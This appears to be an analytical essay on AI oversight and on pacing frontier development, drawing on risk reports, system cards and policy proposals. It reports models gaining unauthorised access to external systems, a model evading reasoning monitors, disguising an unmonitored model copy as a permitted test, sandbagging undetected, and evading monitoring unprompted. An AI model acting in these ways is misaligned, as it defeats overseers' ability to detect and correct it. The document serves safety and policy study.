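Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on the claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards should probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims prove wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument could fail if models are better at covert action or recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities or inclinations change suddenly with scale.

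Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

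The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues had no independent access to the models or the monitoring system for this review, so their doubts are mostly about how much the report showed.

In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. The rating has changed little since then, but the main reason for reassurance, limited capability, matters more than the rating. Limited capability protects a developer only until capability grows, which would happen quickly in an intelligence explosion. Reassurance based mainly on good monitoring might have lasted longer.

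Anthropic's search for past incidents shows that detection can be slow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of scheming, but they are a good test of whether a company can find out what its AI systems have done.

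Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

AI made a search of this size possible, which supports the view that oversight can speed up. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In that time, AI labour would double once or twice at EleutherAI's central pace, or grow more than fiftyfold at ten doublings a year.

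### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. But Astra's written reasoning was usually less informative than Sol's to a monitor that read nothing else.

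Much of this decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often very short or empty, and it tended to leave out the evidence that a monitor needed. When it wrote more, most of the difference disappeared, though not on every test. In one set of health questions, a hint changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI gave models a problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as alternating between capital and small letters. Among reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In one example, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

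OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use such abilities to escape detection. Researchers asked it to do a normal coding task while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as switching off monitoring or copying protected model weights. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. A specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the successful sabotage, but Astra once got past such a monitor by presenting an unmonitored copy of a model as a permitted test. It also sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from treating the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team.

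When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. Astra therefore already has one ability needed for competent scheming. Most of this evidence concerns what Astra can do on request, whereas scheming also requires a model to use such abilities for its own ends. But OpenAI reports that in some cases Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew it was being monitored, which Sol had not done.

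Astra apparently can't hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the danger may therefore be mostly limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. This limit could weaken as models get better at working without written reasoning. In November, OpenAI concluded that monitoring its models through their written reasoning will get harder as they become more intelligent.

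The trend did not fully hold for monitors that saw only the models' actions, which judged Astra more accurately than Sol. Some of this improvement was real, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra hid them more clumsily.

In EleutherAI's terms, OpenAI saw less misbehaviour with a new model whose misbehaviour was also harder to observe. The number of flags alone can't show whether the model misbehaved less or monitors missed more. If 4% of tasks involve serious misbehaviour and monitors notice half of it, they flag 2% of tasks. That figure would fall to 1% if misbehaviour halved, or if it stayed the same and monitors noticed only a quarter of it. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but they don't show how much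 of the fall in flags comes from better behaviour.

EleutherAI proposes a way to tell the difference. Developers would keep old models, the settings they worked in and the original audits, and run each new audit on the old models as well. If new audits stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, developers can estimate the true rate and how much the original audit missed. But if audits of Astra took a year to reach that point, AI labour would have doubled two or three times at the central pace and ten times in the faster case, and the estimate would describe a model long out of date.

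OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't state the limit in the system card but planned to explain its approach in the following months.

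## Whether deliberate slowing could restore the lost time

If oversight can't speed up enough, developers could lengthen the window by slowing capability research. In the three-order example, an explosion cuts the window from two years to six months, so a slowdown would have to add 18 months to restore the lost time. Long training runs and other natural delays might add some of that time anyway. In late 2026, company leaders and forecasters proposed several ways to add more on purpose.

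### Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US law based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The last two principles are a speed limit on AI systems improving AI and pacing the frontier as a whole.

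Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without any human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version without waiting for a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called it an experiment that may grow longer. The company also delayed the start of pretraining for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the models from theft. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. The transfer could help even if it doesn't slow capability research, because it allows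 more oversight in the same window.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much delay these measures would cause. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter measure, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
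|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
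| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

The figures for the waits and the pretraining delay are medians, and those for the long wait come from very wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the long wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He thinks the pretraining figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is only weak confirmation.

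*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median date for the automation of nearly all white-collar work as July 2027. The long wait would move that date to roughly the last three months of 2027. The post's own model puts the milestone in February 2029 because it assumes that AI systems improve more slowly at research whose results are hard to measure.

### Why a repeated wait does more than a single delay

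Six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by less than three days, because research would continue during that time. Staff and AI agents would keep finding better methods, and the postponed model could use everything they find before its training begins.

A waiting period affects every generation. Researchers have to begin work on each new model with the help of an older one, so the new model arrives later, and so does everything that depends on it. Research doesn't stop during the wait, however, so each wait costs less than its full length. For short waits, a simple estimate is:

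delay per generation = w × (1 − 1/m)

- w is the length of the wait.
- m is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with its predecessor.

Suppose the six-month window contains six generations, a month apart, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor would. During a 14-day wait, the company uses the old model to do research that would take about nine days with the new one, so it loses just under five days. Over six generations, this adds up to four weeks. If the wait is so long that the company finishes the next model before it may use the last one, the waits overlap and the formula overstates the delay. The table allows for this and assumes that the rule was in force before the window opened.

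| Wait before each model can help with research | Length of the window | Share of the lost 18 months restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | none |
| 14 days | 6.9 months | 5% |
| 60 days | 9.8 months | 21% |
| 90 days | 11.3 months | 29% |
| 9 months | 18.9 months | 72% |

The value of 1.5 is invented, so the rough agreement with Lifland's figures is partly luck. If each model doubled the pace of research, a 14-day wait would add six weeks instead of four. If new models hardly helped with research, a wait would add almost nothing, but there would also be little acceleration to undo. The AI Futures Project lists the nine-month wait as an option in *How to pace the US frontier* and notes that such a rule has larger effects when progress is faster and therefore riskier.

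Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a higher figure of 84 days by multiplying 14 days by six generations. To be generous to Amodei, Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but still considers less than three months hopelessly inadequate.

A rule like this also has to define when the wait begins, since developers save many versions of a model during training. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that the company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a particular version, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. The company may keep training the model in the meantime, but each later version needs its own wait. The proposal allows training to continue because, if it stopped, developers might save fewer versions for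 testing, and new methods would pile up and produce a larger jump afterwards. The wait might start at ten days and grow to 90, since some problems, such as those involving groups of agents or long tasks, take longer to find.

### Capping the compute for capability research

A compute cap slows research directly, no matter which models the researchers use. Larsen and Dean want each company to log everything that runs on its chips, classify it, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. They would count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, it would move much of that 64% to customers and safety research.

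A formula from Greenblatt gives a rough idea of what a 15% cap would do to this company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to model software progress:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Going from 64% to 15% leaves the company with 23% of its former research compute. If research labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 52% of its former pace (0.23^0.45). If AI systems did all the research and their number fell in proportion to the compute, progress would fall to 23%. The six-month window would last about 12 months in the first case and about 26 in the second. A strict cap could therefore restore between a third of the lost time and all of it, depending mostly on how much of the labour comes from AI systems that need the same chips.

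Tadepalli also argues that more research compute explains over half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which would make limits on that compute more effective. METR had attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. But this is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's actual figures would be better evidence.

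Evidence on whether limiting compute would slow AI progress is mixed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements in two leading models and doubts that compute caps would be enough on their own. However, the compute needed to develop the resource-intensive improvements doubled each year, so a fixed cap might become more restrictive over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, but its model excludes a software-only explosion by assumption. In such an explosion, the stock of chips is already roughly fixed, so slowing its growth would do little. A cap would have to limit how companies use the chips they have.

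The timing of the slowdown matters too. The AI Futures Project expects a constant cap to add most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, before it would be most useful. Greenblatt and Larsen want a company to slow down late for the same reason. Requiring researchers to use older models would allow faster progress early on and slower progress later. It would also postpone the point at which AI systems doing the research could sabotage it or pass on their own goals. If most of the window falls after AI can automate research, as Strawberry Calm's estimates suggest, this requirement would add more of its time inside the window than a constant cap would.

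In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland still rates compute caps as about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. He would ideally combine them, because a cap works immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits. If one turned out to be much more feasible, he would push for that one.

### Checks at each step in capability

Developers could also test their models after every fixed increase in capability. If they tested at every half order of magnitude, they would run six tests in the three-order window however fast progress was, but during the explosion the tests would come one month apart instead of four.

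If a thorough check takes six weeks, developers at the ordinary pace have the results well before the next step. In the explosion, they reach the next step two weeks before the results arrive, and they may already be using the untested model to build its successor. A quarterly check would take place eight times in two years but only twice in six months, with 1.5 orders of magnitude between checks.

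Capability checks lengthen the window between crude and competent scheming only if progress stops until the model passes. Six stops of six weeks each would add a little over eight months, bringing the window to about 14 months. The added time would be the same however fast AI was advancing.

In the strictest version of this idea, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before continuing. AI Futures Project researchers consider a limit on risk the best system in principle. A company with strong evidence of safety could continue at full speed, so it would have a reason to choose designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor. If it caught a model trying to pass on its own goals, it would have to withdraw the model and fix the problem, whereas a compute cap would let it keep using the model.

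They illustrate the idea with a takeoff that carries a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed. Limiting each of three companies to an average risk of about 1% a month might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. They acknowledge that 1% a month is an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry, and that even this limit could be extremely hard to meet.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that such a system would fail at present. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. The system might also stop development too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake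 near the edge, with brakes that might work less well than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it had built anything that failed a check.

METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest that such a case is hard to make even for today's models. Scheming makes Westover's objection even stronger, because a competent schemer would probably pass any check that relies on the best available oversight. The checks would work best while scheming was still crude and would become unreliable as it became competent. A waiting period or a compute cap doesn't require anyone to detect scheming, so it would still give developers more time after that point, though they might not know how to use it.

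For now, Westover would prefer blunt rules, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research, or cutting the compute for that research to zero or to 10% of its end-of-2026 level. Lifland likewise thinks compute caps are more promising than Amodei does.

### OpenAI's capability limits and the dispute over perplexity

On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going past a limit, and the limits would change over time. This capability check could lengthen the window by stopping progress, but it would also depend on how well anyone can judge the safeguards.

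The companies would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments.

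Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

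This last objection matters especially for scheming. If Hobbhahn is right that most scheming comes from reinforcement learning, a limit on perplexity could encourage the kind of training most likely to produce it. A company might even cross the whole window without reaching the limit. However, holding perplexity steady might also keep reasoning readable for longer, since models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. It is unclear whether this benefit would outweigh the effect of more reinforcement learning, and a limit based on several measures would probably be safer.

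### Lead time and rivals

A company that slows down alone can add only as much time as it is willing to lose to its competitors. Constantin reports that Amodei wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the example, a 14-day wait delays a company by four weeks over the whole window, which it might be able to accept. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by about four to five months and could use up its entire lead. This may explain why Anthropic has adopted the short wait and asked Congress to require the long one.

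Häggström rejects this reasoning and thinks a company on track to destroy the world should delay as long as it can, whatever its rivals do. His argument is hard to answer if stopping would prevent or postpone the disaster, but weaker if a less careful company would soon take the lead. Even then, a unilateral stop might persuade governments or competitors that the danger is serious.

A law could solve this problem within the US, but it could not remove the competition with China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Domestic rules could therefore add at most about a year, which in the example is two thirds of the 18 months lost to the explosion.

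Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US could slow down now and still move faster later, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, compute increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how fast they work. One objection is that China might pool its compute when the US can't. If three American companies split the US compute equally, each would have only three times as much as a single Chinese project.

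Amodei also thinks the US has some room to slow down. He wrote in his September essay that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. He supports coordination with China and wants to keep restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate.

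The main disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rarely mentions international coordination in his second essay. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing and try to slow China down.

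The AI Futures Project prefers the agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China pause together and later resume development under shared rules. All AI research would be public, so each side could see what the other was doing and object to it. The project thinks international agreements could add years and possibly decades, enough to restore the ordinary two-year window several times over and give developers time to try out better ways of judging risk.

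Such an agreement would be harder to reach and to enforce. Each government would have to check that the other had no hidden data centres, and both would probably demand much more access than an American regulator needs. If the agreement collapsed, the unused chips would allow very rapid progress, which could also be dangerous. *Plan A* therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement to destroy the chips if the deal breaks down.

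AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes when restricting training compute leads to faster progress later. The restriction must end suddenly, or someone must evade it, and developers must then be able to catch up to where they would have been without it. If both conditions were met midway through the window between crude and competent scheming, the rest of the window could pass faster than it would have with no restriction. The risk would be much lower if the restriction ended gradually.

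### The case against slowing

Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht also thinks that halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but he is more open to controlling the speed. He complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means in practice, so policymakers in a hurry could adopt a badly flawed version.

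A pause could also last much longer than intended. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, because AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart once momentum was lost. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a permanent stop very unlikely, because people wouldn't forget about a technology that valuable. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. The argument about investment is more plausible for a long halt than for a 60-day wait, during which companies could keep selling their existing models.

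Laws may arrive too late to help. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposals argued that no existing US statute clearly allows the government to pace AI development, and that a new one would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the government had already pressured AI companies without a specific law. These are only commenters' opinions, but even a one-year delay would be serious. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that avoiding catastrophe may well require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore recommends persuading the companies directly or lobbying California, and turning to the federal government mainly if there is an incident much worse than the one at Hugging Face.

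A company may also be able to get much of the benefit without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra compute for safety research from either its customers or its capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In a case where going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, this approach lowers the chance to 51% if the company does most of the safety work early. In a case where the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

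On these numbers, how a company uses its chips matters more than a modest delay. But the model sets a deadline for every capability milestone, so the result may not apply to a slowdown of many years. It also assumes that more compute produces more useful safety knowledge. If people need months to understand the results, as in the earlier examples of oversight, extra chips can't replace the lost time. And a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be a strong reason to slow down as well.
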